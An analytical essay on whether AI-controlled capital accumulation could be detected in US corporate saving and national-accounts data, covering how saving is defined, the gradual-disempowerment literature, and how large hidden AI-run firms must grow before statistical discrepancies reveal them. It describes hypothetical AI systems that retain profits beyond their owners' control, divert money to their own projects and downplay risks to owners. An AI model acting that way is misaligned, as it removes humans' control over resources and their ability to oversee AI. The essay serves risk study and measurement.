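# Detecting AI-Controlled Capital Accumulation from Corporate Saving Data

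## What corporate saving measures and what AI-controlled accumulation would be

Corporate saving is the profit that companies keep after paying tax and dividends. Statistical offices publish it alongside gross domestic product (GDP), and economists mostly use it to study how firms pay for new buildings, machines and software. Writers on AI risk have recently given another reason to study it, because some of them expect AI systems to run firms that reinvest their profits year after year without paying any human being. The corporate saving figure would include those profits, but it is not obvious that anyone could tell them apart from other firms' profits.

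### From profit to net lending

The U.S. figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), whose *Corporate Profits* (2019) gives the definitions. BEA counts profit as income from current production. It excludes capital gains and the dividends a company receives, and it deducts depreciation (the yearly loss of value of a firm's buildings, equipment and software) based on what replacing those assets would cost now. Tax write-offs follow different rules, so when Congress lets firms deduct new equipment faster, the profit on their tax returns falls but BEA's pre-tax measure does not change.

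An invented firm shows the rest. It makes $100 million before tax, after charging $40 million of depreciation.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 100 |
| Tax | −20 |
| After-tax profit | 80 |
| Dividends | −30 |
| **Net corporate saving (undistributed profits)** | **50** |
| Depreciation, added back | +40 |
| **Gross corporate saving** | **90** |
| Capital spending | −70 |
| **Net lending** | **20** |

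The $50 million line is BEA's measure of corporate saving from profits. Depreciation is a cost, but the firm makes no payment for it, so adding it back gives the $90 million of its own money that the firm can spend. BEA publishes a similar figure, net cash flow, which also subtracts capital transfers. These are payments a firm makes in connection with assets without getting anything in return, and the invented firm makes none.

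The firm spends $70 million on new plant and ends the year with $20 million to lend to the rest of the economy. Leaving the money in the bank counts as lending. If the firm had spent $120 million, its net lending would have been minus $30 million, and it would have had to borrow or issue shares. Its net saving is $50 million in both cases.

Saving is also a poor guide to what shareholders receive, because undistributed profits exclude dividends but not the money firms spend buying back their own shares. If the firm spent its spare $20 million on a buyback, shareholders would receive $50 million in all, but its saving would still be $50 million. BEA also subtracts the dividends that US corporations receive from those they pay. If the firm's only shareholder were another US company that kept the $30 million, the two companies' combined saving would be $80 million, as though the firm had paid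 no dividend. Many US companies paid dividends early, in the last quarter of 2012, which reduced saving for that quarter by the amount they moved but did not change gross domestic income.

### Who runs the firm, who controls its payouts, who owns it

Nothing in that table depends on who made the decisions. In a corner shop, one person does the daily work, decides how much money to take out, and owns the business. In a listed company, salaried managers run the business, a board sets the dividend, and shareholders own the stock, sometimes alongside a founder whose special shares carry a majority of the votes.

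An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. Being AI-run does not determine where a firm's profits go. AI-controlled accumulation is a narrower term, meaning that the firm's capital grows, AI systems decide how much profit it keeps and how to reinvest it, and no human can in practice compel a payout. Below are four versions of the invented firm.

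| Who runs it | Who can compel a payout | Who owns it | Net saving, $ million | AI-controlled accumulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human managers | Shareholders, through the board | Humans | 50 | No |
| AI systems | Shareholders, through the board | Humans | 50 | No |
| AI systems | Nobody, in practice | Humans | 50 | Yes |
| AI systems | Nobody | No human | 50 | Yes |

A firm with no human owner needs an unusual legal form. A firm whose human shareholders cannot get at its money is harder to identify. A lawyer might find nothing wrong with it, because the share register lists people, and those people may even have votes. It also pays out $30 million, because its AI systems chose that amount. A dividend therefore doesn't prove that shareholders could have demanded one.

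Economists who study how to share the gains from AI already distinguish income from control. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over machines in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include full robotics. A basic income gives people cash, plus a vote for the politicians who tax the firms. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares, with or without voting rights. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine owners who hold a switch that can stop the equipment. Someone with a non-voting share in a thriving AI-run firm may earn a good income from it but have no influence on whether that income continues.

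### Where the worry comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and that pay for labour has made up around 60% of it for over a century. People spend what they earn by working, so to make money, firms have to make things people want. The paper argues that this arrangement has served human interests only because firms, states and cultures needed people. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, wages shrink and households lose their main way of steering production.

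Firms hand AI systems decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force this, because a company that keeps people checking every choice will lose to one that does not. Regulation also encourages it, since employing a person involves minimum wages, social security contributions and income tax, and AI systems have few equivalent costs.

They describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy toward purposes of no use to humans. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. The mild outcome is harder to detect in statistics, because GDP would be booming. *Some Simple Economics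 of AGI* (2026) calls a similar state the "Hollow Economy", with "explosive measured activity" and very little human control.

Two earlier stories anticipate the argument. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a hypothetical economy in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods for other algorithm-run companies, without serving any human purpose. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated firms that trade among themselves until they need nothing from outside, while their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve humanity or merely appease it.

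Retained profit comes into this because it settles who chooses what gets built next. When a firm pays out all its profit, its shareholders have the money and can put it where they like. When it keeps the profit, whoever controls the firm chooses. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the accumulation into equations. Let K be the physical capital in a country, r the return on it, and ζ the fraction whose returns go to someone other than the country's own population. Before tax, domestic households then receive

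(1 − ζ) × r × K

from capital. Once AI can do every essential task, the share of income going to physical capital, chips and robots included, rises toward 100% in their model, and the shares of human work and of AI software both fall toward zero. Software copies itself onto whatever hardware exists, so the hardware is what stays scarce. In the case they call a dual economy, AI systems pile up physical capital of their own beside the human-owned stock, and ζ climbs toward 1. Growiec and colleagues assume the step that matters most here. AI systems come to administer the proceeds because managers chasing market share let them, or because they take control by force, and nothing in the equations makes either happen.

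### Whether ownership is enough

Some people expect humans to go on collecting the profits even if AI systems come to run most large firms. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, gives several reasons. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income, and capital belongs to humans. If they do earn wages, anyone can add more of them by building more computers, which should push their pay down to the cost of running them. If that fails, governments can tax AI earnings at more than half. The strongest argument is that competition pushes owners to stop supervising AI systems but doesn't reward them for letting the systems keep the profits. An owner can compete perfectly well by letting AI systems make as much money as possible, unsupervised, and then keeping the money.

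*Machine intelligence and capital*, in the same camp, notes that machines differ from workers in that whoever produces them can own and control them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* relays a further argument, that everyone will get equally good investment advice from AI and so earn the same return, which would freeze today's shares of wealth in place at the expense of anyone who starts with nothing. Even Scott Alexander, writing in Slate Star Codex, partly agrees. People must fund the first corporation, so humans should remain "the stockholders of last resort" however many corporations own one another after that. But he cautions that if a hundred layers lie between a mining company and any person, and each layer wants something slightly different from the one below, the mining company may serve nobody. On the legal side, *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses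 corporations that AI agents run for human owners, and observes that an owner will not be inclined to let the AI use the firm's assets for its private ends.

The opposing camp thinks owning shares protects people very little. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity with the landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and running the state, and within a century or two had become marginal. New fortunes came from factories and railways, in firms that the old families had not bought into. If 1% of value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically and halves after 69 rounds. The essay's guess is that incumbents capture less than half of the value in each round, in which case seven rounds would leave them with under 1%.

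This analogy is weaker than it looks. The mill owners who overtook the dukes were people who owned their mills, so one group of human owners displaced another. For the leak to run from humans to AI systems, those systems must be able to hold what they earn, and the other camp says competition will not bring that about.

The essay's last argument applies even if AI systems own nothing. Investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more, care about one firm while the investor holds hundreds, and are on the spot. In practice, shareholders can do little beyond stopping the worst abuses. If AI systems that think faster than any shareholder replaced the managers, in industries that no outsider understands, even that check would weaken. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, makes the same point against the economist Tyler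 Cowen, whom he reads as assuming that humans will own all AI and therefore control it. He replies that people with a goal will do best by giving an AI system resources and leaving it alone, so hands-off owners will outperform the rest and humans will lose control even if every system does as its owner asked.

Ownership also depends on someone enforcing the owner's rights. Kulveit points out in the 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that property often amounts to a row in a database that a state stands ready to defend, and that economic models take this defence for granted. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that democracy and the welfare state spread when industry needed workers who could organise, and could fade when it no longer does. But they note that rich countries today make large transfers to elderly and disabled people, whose labour they don't rely on, and argue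 that this could continue.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes the most believable way for accumulation to pass from human to AI control. In its scenario, owners come to accept that their AI systems spend some of the money on the systems' own projects. They prefer AI products that play down the long-term downsides, and they dismiss people who object. The human share of the economy shrinks without any owner losing a lawsuit.

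Corporate saving data record how much firms kept, but the dispute is over how much their owners could have taken out. One shareholder who needs cash can sell shares to someone else, even if the firm pays no dividend. People as a group can't get cash this way, because a sale only moves money between them. Money leaves the firm only when it pays a dividend, buys back stock or winds up. If human owners can still get the money out whenever they insist, a firm that retains all its earnings for thirty years has only made them wait. If they can't, the same accounts describe wealth that no human will ever spend.

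### Ordinary reasons for high saving

Any test for AI-controlled accumulation has to rule out more ordinary explanations for high saving. The obvious one is an investment boom. Suppose the invented firm cancels its dividend to build a second factory. Net saving rises from $50 million to $80 million, and gross saving rises from $90 million to $120 million. Shareholders will welcome this if the factory will earn more than they could get elsewhere.

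Tax gives owners another reason to leave profits inside the company. In many countries, shareholders owe tax on dividends when they receive them, but owe tax on a rising share price only after they sell. Retaining profits delays the tax, sometimes for decades. Tax can also speed up payouts, as in late 2012, when many companies paid dividends early to get ahead of tax increases due in January.

Private and offshore ownership is harder to deal with because a human beneficiary exists but doesn't appear in the statistics. BEA's profit total covers both private and listed corporations but doesn't record who owns them. It also includes foreign income. About $403 billion of the $2,057 billion in US corporate profits for 2015 was net income from the rest of the world. Part of such income is reinvested earnings, which are profits that a foreign-owned company keeps but that statisticians treat as paid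 to the foreign owner and invested back. A family that owns a business through a chain of foreign companies can leave its profits there for a generation, and an outsider would see the capital grow without seeing any person receive the profits. The model that Growiec and colleagues use also doesn't distinguish foreign owners from autonomous AI. It deliberately uses the symbol ζ for both, because which of them receives the gains doesn't affect inequality among a country's own residents.

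## How a self-expanding firm would appear in the national accounts

Suppose AI systems are running a firm with the goal of expanding it, and the firm has just made a profit of $100 million. How its growth appears in the national accounts depends on what it does with the profit. For simplicity, assume the firm pays no tax and has no depreciation yet, so its net and gross saving are equal.

| What the firm does with its 100 | Saving | Investment | Net lending |
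|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it and builds a data centre | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Keeps it in the bank | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pays it as a dividend, sells 100 of new shares and builds the data centre | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Buys back 100 of its own shares | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Spends it on computing that counts as a current cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net lending is saving minus investment in every row. In the last row, the firm deducts its computing bill from revenue before calculating profit, which leaves no profit to save.

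A company that funds all its growth from its own profit could double in size every year without changing the corporate sector's net lending, because its saving and investment rise by the same amount. A firm that pays its whole profit to shareholders and builds nothing also has net lending of zero. The firm that best fits the concerns in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore can't be detected from the sector's net lending, only from the rise in saving and investment.

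The bank deposit counts as lending because the bank has in effect borrowed the money, according to the draft *Capital account* chapter of the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, the international handbook for national accounts. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the handbook in June 2025. Selling shares also counts as borrowing, even though the firm never has to repay anybody, so the firm that sells new shares for 100 has net lending of minus 100.

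A firm that pays out its profit and raises the money again by issuing shares ends the year with the same data centre as a firm that kept its profit. If the shareholders who received the dividend also buy the new shares, they end up in the same position as if the firm had kept the profit, apart from any tax on the dividend. Corporate saving is 0 for the first firm and 100 for the second, because the first firm's shareholders do the saving themselves. In this case the difference in saving does reflect a difference in control, since the first firm's shareholders had to decide to reinvest the money, while the second firm could keep it without asking them.

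A young firm's saving can be negative. Suppose a firm earns 60 from customers, spends 160 on staff, electricity and rented computing, buys 200 worth of servers, and sells 300 of new shares to cover the gap. Its saving is minus 100, its investment is 200 and its net lending is minus 300. Investors can refuse to supply this money, which gives humans a real check on the firm, but only until its revenue covers its spending. A search for firms with high saving would miss this one during the years when it was building most of its capital.

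### Buybacks

A firm that spends 100 buying back its shares has the same three numbers as a firm that leaves 100 in the bank, even though the first firm has paid the money to its shareholders and the second still has it. This is because the accounts treat a dividend as income paid out of profit, but a buyback as a financial transaction, in which the firm swaps cash for shares that then cease to exist. Financial transactions come after saving in the accounts, so a buyback does not reduce saving.

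National accountants considered changing this. The IMF's *Recording of share buybacks*, a proposal for the fund's manual on government finance statistics, describes an alternative in which statisticians would have recorded the actual purchase along with an imaginary dividend and its imaginary reinvestment by shareholders. They already treat the profits that foreign-owned companies keep in much the same way. The buyback row in the table would then read 0, 0, 0, like the row for an ordinary dividend.

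One objection was that governments could abuse the rule by buying a company's shares in advance and selling them back during a buyback, which would let them generate revenue whenever they wanted. A possible remedy was to subject the imaginary dividends to the test that statisticians use for "super dividends", payments so large that they count as a withdrawal of capital instead of income. But this needed more study, and in 2023 the international expert group on national accounts decided to leave the treatment of buybacks unchanged. The 2025 handbook contains an explicit rule that buybacks are not dividends.

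Corporate saving includes a large amount of money that companies have paid to shareholders through buybacks. Listed companies bought back a record $1.46 trillion of their shares in 2025, according to a study by the investment manager Capital Group reported in the financial magazine The Asset. Their buybacks equalled 75% of their dividends worldwide, and the American companies in the study spent $147 on buybacks for every $100 they paid in dividends.

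The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* separate cash from buybacks. Their table for nonfinancial corporations runs from profit through saving and capital spending to net lending, and it also has lines for bank deposits and net equity issues (shares sold minus shares bought back). For a single firm, those two lines would show whether it was accumulating cash or buying back shares. They help less for a whole sector, because a young AI company's share sales offset an equal amount of buybacks by an oil company.

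### Growth by purchase and by rising prices

A firm can also expand by buying existing assets. If it keeps its 100 and buys farmland from a family, its saving is 100 and its net lending is 0, just as if it had built a data centre. But national investment does not rise, because the family's sale offsets the firm's purchase. The same is true when one company sells a used factory to another, except that lawyers' fees and other transfer costs count as investment. If AI-run businesses were outbidding people for land, as in the severe outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, national investment figures would hardly show it.

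Capital gains are even harder to see in saving data. If the firm puts its 100 into shares and they double, it has gained another 100, but its saving is unchanged because the national accounts record gains in asset prices in a separate revaluation account. BEA notes that its profit measure did not show the big run-up in the late 1990s that other measures did, since most of it came from capital gains. Excluding these gains makes sense for measuring production, but it leaves out one of the easier ways for a well-informed machine investor to increase its wealth.

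### Which AI costs count as investment

The row in which the firm spends 100 on computing and records no asset applies to only some kinds of computing. Spending counts as investment if it buys something that the firm will use in production for more than a year, and as a current cost otherwise. BEA (2026) sorts the costs of an AI vendor into servers and storage racks, developers and data scientists, energy, materials such as semiconductors, and services such as cloud computing. Only the servers and racks are clearly investment, but some of the other costs can count as investment, depending on how the firm uses what it buys.

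| What the firm pays for | How it counts | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers it owns | Investment | They last more than a year |
| Cloud computing by the hour, for daily operations | Current cost | The firm uses it up at once |
| A dedicated server on a long contract | Investment, with a loan to pay for it | The user bears the operating risk |
| A software licence for more than a year | Investment | Yearly licences that renew automatically also qualify |
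| A three-month AI licence | Current cost | It runs for less than a year |
| In-house software and research | Investment | The firm expects lasting benefit |
| Cloud computing to train a new model | Investment | The firm books it as research |
| Electricity and routine maintenance | Current cost | They keep existing equipment running |

The entries on licences and dedicated servers follow the draft of the United Nations' *Digitalisation* chapter in the 2025 handbook. Statisticians normally value research at its cost, including the cost of failed projects, so an abandoned training run still adds to investment.

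*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper by BEA economists, gives two examples of how the accounts treat AI differently when a company builds it and when a company pays to use it. In the first, a telephone company uses its existing resources to create an AI customer-service program, with the research valued at $50 and the software at $50. Both count as investment, and because the company made the asset for itself, the accounts add the whole $100 to its operating surplus, the income from which profit comes. In the second, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is a current cost, and the company's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) is $75.

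If the firm with 100 to spend uses rented computing to answer customers, its saving, investment and net lending are all 0. If it uses the same computing to train a model that it will run for years, the model enters the accounts as an asset worth 100, which restores the firm's profit. Saving and investment are then both 100 and net lending is 0, as for the firm that built a data centre. Net lending is the same in both cases because booking the payment to the cloud company as investment instead of a current cost raises saving and investment equally. But net lending is also 0 whenever a firm reinvests everything, so it cannot reveal that reinvestment.

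Renting also puts the growth in another company's accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of deploying a modern rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including building and cooling. Renting an equivalent rack costs between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. An AI-run firm that buys the rack records $4.5 million of investment, while one that rents it for daily operations records a current cost of at least $6.6 million a year and no capital. The cloud company spends about $0.2 million a year to run the rack, so before depreciation most of the rent becomes its surplus. If it keeps that money, the saving belongs to a company with ordinary human shareholders, even if humans have little say in the firm paying the rent.

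The boundary is also hard to apply. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official figures may wrongly treat some AI servers as current inputs, partly because firms buy them under confidential long-term contracts. The rules also change over time. The 2025 handbook counts data that a firm gathers for its own use as an asset, and BEA's *Research Spotlight* presents experimental estimates that do the same. Including such estimates in the main accounts would raise measured investment and value added even if no firm changed what it does.

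The United Nations chapter on digitalisation recognises that an AI program can get better as a firm uses it, but it tells statisticians not to record this learning as investment, because its cost is probably small. They may instead assume that the program will last longer, which slows its depreciation. This shortcut is reasonable for a translation tool, but it leaves out the most important growth in a firm whose main asset is a system that improves itself as it works.

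Even when statisticians classify AI spending correctly, they can't separate it from other spending in the accounts. In *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP*, Highfill and colleagues note that the detailed US product tables distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws but have no category solely for AI. Redmond (2026), of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains in *AI and the rise of software investment* that productivity figures capture the use of AI only implicitly, as part of software. The new United Nations handbook encourages countries to report AI systems separately within software, which would help identify the AI that firms own but not the AI services they buy by the hour.

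### What each explanation predicts

The next table compares AI-controlled accumulation with the ordinary explanations for high saving. A plus means that the explanation, in its usual form, raises the item compared with firms that pay out and invest a normal share of their profit, a minus means that it lowers the item, and a zero means that it does neither. The labour share is employees' pay as a fraction of the income from production. Pay was about 62% of US national income in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026). External finance is money from new loans and new shares.

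| Explanation | Saving | Investment | Net lending | Dividends | Labour share | External finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-controlled accumulation | + | + | 0 | − | − | 0 |
| Investment boom | 0 | + | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Tax-driven retention | + | 0 | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| Private or offshore ownership | + | 0 | + | − | 0 | 0 |

Tax-driven retention and private ownership have identical rows. In both, a human owner prefers to leave wealth inside the company, and often the same person has both reasons for doing so. Offshore ownership can look different because of how reinvested earnings are treated. According to a 2003 IMF paper, a company wholly owned by foreign direct investors has no saving, however much profit it keeps, so the plus becomes a zero in the country where the company operates. Firms that shift profits abroad also distort each country's figures, but Chen, Karabarbounis and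 Neiman (2016) observe that these distortions should cancel out in world totals. Family firms that never pay a dividend would still affect those totals.

An investment boom differs from AI-controlled accumulation in every column except investment only when firms finance the boom with outside money. When they pay for expansion out of profit, as in the earlier example of the cancelled dividend, saving rises, dividends fall and net lending stays at zero. AI data centres may be especially likely to expand this way. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used centre earns back its cost in about a year, so an operator could pay for the next one out of the rent from the last. They also expect short-lived equipment to depress free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending), which limits how much a company can distribute to its investors. Low payouts could therefore result from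 how quickly the chips go out of date, even if shareholders were in full control.

An AI-controlled firm can also be mistaken for a human-run one. If it sells new shares to pay for its servers, it looks like a firm in an ordinary boom, with negative net lending and high external finance. If it saves cash for a later purchase, it shows the same pattern in the accounts as a family firm, except for its labour share.

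The labour share is thus the only column that sets AI-controlled accumulation apart from the other cases, and the same combination has occurred before without it. *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that corporate saving rose around the world as the labour share fell. Profits grew, while dividends stayed roughly constant as a share of global GDP. Firms whose profits grew most also raised their saving rates most, but their dividends did not differ significantly from other firms'. According to the NBER's summary of the paper, companies used much of the surplus to build up cash. The rise began around 1980, so AI-run firms cannot explain it.

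A falling labour share also shows only who does the work, not whether owners can get money out of the firm, since an AI-run firm can have equally few employees in either case. Nor does a firm's own payroll show how much it depends on people, because it may buy goods and services that other companies' employees produce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking computing costs as a percentage of AI research spending. It also cites Trammell's broader measure, the "network-adjusted capital share", which would follow a process through its suppliers to determine whether it could continue without human labour anywhere in the chain. That would be a much better test of whether a group of firms could do without workers. It would still not distinguish a chain of automated firms that nobody can get money out of from one owned by a single person who could withdraw all its money at any time.

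## How large AI-run firms must be before aggregates could show them

An AI-run firm that keeps its profit adds to corporate saving from its first profitable year, but nobody could detect it in national statistics while its saving was smaller than the errors in them. In the US figures, those errors run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### How large the errors are

The Federal Reserve estimates how much money nonfinancial corporations (companies other than banks, insurers and the like) receive and what they do with it. The two totals should be equal, because every dollar a company receives goes somewhere, even if only into its bank account. They never quite match, because the Fed builds them from different source data, and it publishes the difference as a statistical discrepancy. The calculation for 2025 below comes from the Federal Reserve's June 2026 table.

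| Nonfinancial corporations, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Gross saving, after capital transfers | 3,184.2 |
| New debts and shares, net of repayments and buybacks | 1,495.2 |
| **Money coming in** | **4,679.4** |
| Capital spending | 3,075.7 |
| Net purchases of financial assets, including bank deposits | 1,396.2 |
| **Money going out** | **4,471.9** |
| **Statistical discrepancy** | **207.5** |

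The accounts don't show how companies used $207.5 billion, or 6.5% of their gross saving. Companies need not have hidden this money, since a mistake in any of the four components would have the same effect. The Federal Reserve's *Release Highlights* attributes the discrepancy to measurement errors, missing information and inconsistent sources, and says the size of the uncertainty "cannot be quantified". It treats the discrepancy as one indication of how good the source data are.

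The quarterly figures vary much more. In the four quarters of 2025, the discrepancy was −$464.9 billion, $778.4 billion, $866.5 billion and −$350.0 billion. The Fed reports these as annual rates, multiplying each quarter by four to make it comparable with a full year, so the actual gap in the third quarter was about $217 billion. Part of the variation comes from differences in seasonal adjustment, which tend to cancel out over a year, so the annual figure is a better benchmark.

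The 2025 discrepancy was not unusually large. In the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Sector Discrepancy, Transactions*, the discrepancy was larger in absolute value in nine of the 25 years from 2000 to 2024. It reached $657.9 billion in 2012 and −$410.4 billion in 2017. It was positive every year from 2011 to 2014 and totaled almost $2 trillion over that period. Anyone looking for hidden corporate accumulation in those years would have found a large sum that companies apparently received and never used, even though no AI system could have run a company then.

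The discrepancy also changes after publication. The 2024 figure was $143.9 billion in January 2026 and $32.8 billion in June. A related measure, which compares two estimates of net lending, was only $77.8 billion for 2025, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Statistical Discrepancy (IMA), Transactions*.

The discrepancy mixes errors in saving with errors in investment, debts and financial assets, so revisions to profits are a more direct check. In a BEA study of 1983 to 2009, revisions to corporate profits, regardless of direction, averaged 6.5 percentage points at the first annual estimate, 4.2 at the second and 3.2 at the third. Revisions to employees' pay averaged 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Nonfinancial corporations earned about $2,920 billion before tax in 2024, and 6.5% of that is $190 billion, close to the discrepancy for 2025. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests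 that $200 billion is a sensible order of magnitude.

These revisions change saving by a larger percentage than they change profit, because saving is what remains of profit after tax and dividends. For example, the invented firm from the first section makes $100 million before tax and saves $50 million. If statisticians raise its profit by 6.5% and leave its tax and dividends unchanged, its saving rises by 13%.

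Estimates of corporate saving can still change after a small early revision. In June, the Federal Reserve put nonfinancial corporations' net saving in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $676.9 billion. In September it raised the figure by about 2%, to $692.0 billion. The best evidence is tax-return data, which the Fed then had for these companies only up to 2024. BEA typically reopens the past five years of its statistics for revision each fall (BEA 2026).

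New tax data can change the estimates substantially. In the same September release, the Fed used new tax returns to revise its figures for the sector from 2024 onward. Its estimate of net lending in the first quarter of 2025, calculated from financial assets and debts, went from $375.4 billion to −$294.3 billion. The revision came more than a year after the quarter ended, and it reclassified the sector from a large lender to a large borrower. A two-year wait for tax returns also matters more for fast-growing firms, because a group that doubles in size every year is four times as big by the time its returns reach the Fed.

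### How long a growing group would stay hidden

Suppose a group of AI-run firms has capital K and earns an after-tax return r on it, so that its yearly profit is r × K. If it keeps everything, its saving is also r × K, and its capital grows at the rate r. A group that starts with capital K₀ will, after t years, be saving

r × K₀ × (1 + r)^t

a year. Let D be the discrepancy it has to match. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

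t = ln(D ÷ (r × K₀)) ÷ ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a return of 100% and a start of $1 billion, the group saves $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the next and $4 billion in the one after that. Seven years after the start it is saving $128 billion a year, and after eight years $256 billion, which is more than the 2025 discrepancy of $207.5 billion.

| Return on capital | Capital needed to match the 2025 discrepancy, $ billion | Years from $1 million | Years from $1 billion | Further years until it saves as much as all US nonfinancial corporations did in 2025 |
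|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,383 | 101 | 52 | 20 |
| 50% | 415 | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| 100% | 207.5 | 18 | 8 | 4 |

At 15%, the group would stay hidden in the aggregates for half a century, by which time it would own about $1.4 trillion of capital and people would presumably have heard of its firms. That capital is around 4% of the $32.8 trillion of real estate, equipment, software and inventories that nonfinancial corporations held in mid-2026.

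Fast growth is more worrying because it leaves less time to interpret the data. A group that doubles every year needs only 0.6% of the sector's assets to match the discrepancy, but four years later it would save as much as the 2025 gross saving of all nonfinancial corporations. If statisticians needed two years to get the tax returns and another year to agree on how to interpret them, the group would be eight times larger by then.

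Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year. That is a return of roughly 100% before depreciation, far more than an ordinary business earns. Chips go out of date quickly, so the return after depreciation would be a good deal lower, and that lower return determines how fast the firm can grow from its own profit.

The formula assumes that the return r stays constant, which is doubtful for anything that grows a thousandfold. If the group runs short of customers, electricity or land, r will fall and the group will take longer to reach the threshold. The formula also assumes that the group gets no outside money. Selling shares or borrowing would let it reach the threshold sooner.

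The threshold may also change. If D grew by 5% a year along with the economy, the wait would rise from 52 to 80 years at a 15% return and from 15 to 17 years at 50%, and would stay close to 8 years at 100%. If D stayed fixed but were set at the smaller measure of the discrepancy, $77.8 billion, the waits would be about 45, 12 and 6 years. For a fast-growing group, the choice of measure changes the wait by only about two or three years.

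The weakest assumption is that the group's profits are new to the economy. If an AI-run firm earns and saves $100 million, but takes $60 million of that from rivals who would have saved half of it, total corporate saving rises by $70 million instead of $100 million. The calculation also assumes that every firm in the group is a US nonfinancial corporation, so an AI-run trading fund would not appear in this table. A firm that rents its computing for daily operations would report less profit, as the previous section explains.

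### Where the growth would start

A starting point of $1 billion is a generous assumption for detecting these firms. Public evidence on companies without staff is thin. *Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul and GLaDOS, 2026), a self-published survey from March 2026, gives no revenue for any company with no humans in it and describes full autonomy as rare and mostly an aspiration. More commonly, one person used AI agents to do the work of 10 to 15 people, and some content and consulting firms of this kind were bringing in $500,000 to $1 million a year or more.

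Even if each such firm had $1 million in revenue and kept all of it as profit, it would take 207,500 of them to match the 2025 discrepancy. At a 20% profit margin, it would take over a million. None of them would be a case of AI-controlled accumulation, because the one human in each firm can take the money out at any time.

Other examples in the survey show AI systems taking over operations in someone else's business. A defence-technology entrepreneur in Florida runs a company with 15 custom AI agents in roles such as legal, finance and chief of staff, and reports saving 20 hours a week. A logistics hub in China opened in February 2026 with no workers on site. The bookkeeping startup Pilot sells an AI accountant that it calls fully autonomous. The hub may well have a lot of capital, but none of these descriptions suggests that an AI system decides what happens to the profits.

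Each tenfold reduction in starting capital adds a fixed number of years to the time a group needs to reach a given size: about 16 years at a 15% return, about 6 at 50%, and just over 3 at 100%. A group that starts with $1 million therefore needs more than a century at 15% to grow large enough that aggregates could show it, but only 18 years at 100%.

Accumulation might instead begin in a large existing company whose owners lose the ability to compel a payout. Such a company would skip the slow early years, but it would be harder to detect because its saving was already in the total. Only the dividends it stopped paying would be new saving, and if the AI systems left the dividend unchanged, its saving would not change either.

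US nonfinancial corporations paid $1,401 billion in net dividends in 2025. To move corporate saving by as much as the discrepancy, AI systems would have to take over firms that pay about 15% of those dividends and eliminate those firms' dividends entirely. More probably, they would keep payouts steady for a while, since a sudden cut would attract shareholders' attention, and put the growth in profits into expansion.

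### What saving would have been without them

Even if saving by AI-run firms were as large as the discrepancy, detecting it would require estimating how much companies would have saved without those firms and subtracting that from the published figure. The estimate would have to be a forecast, and corporate saving is hard to forecast.

According to FRED's *Net private saving*, the undistributed profits of US corporations rose from an annual rate of $1,080 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1,618 billion a year later. The $538 billion increase is more than two and a half times the 2025 discrepancy. FRED's *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business* shows the undistributed profits of nonfinancial corporations rising from $647 billion to $870 billion in a single quarter of 2025, then falling to $744 billion by early 2026. Total profits have been just as volatile. They rose by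 $384.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a figure that already reflects a downward revision of $16.9 billion in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), and by another $206.0 billion in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Suppose, optimistically, that a forecaster could predict ordinary saving to within about $200 billion. If the forecast errors have nothing to do with the measurement errors, the typical combined error is

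√(207.5² + 200²) ≈ $288 billion

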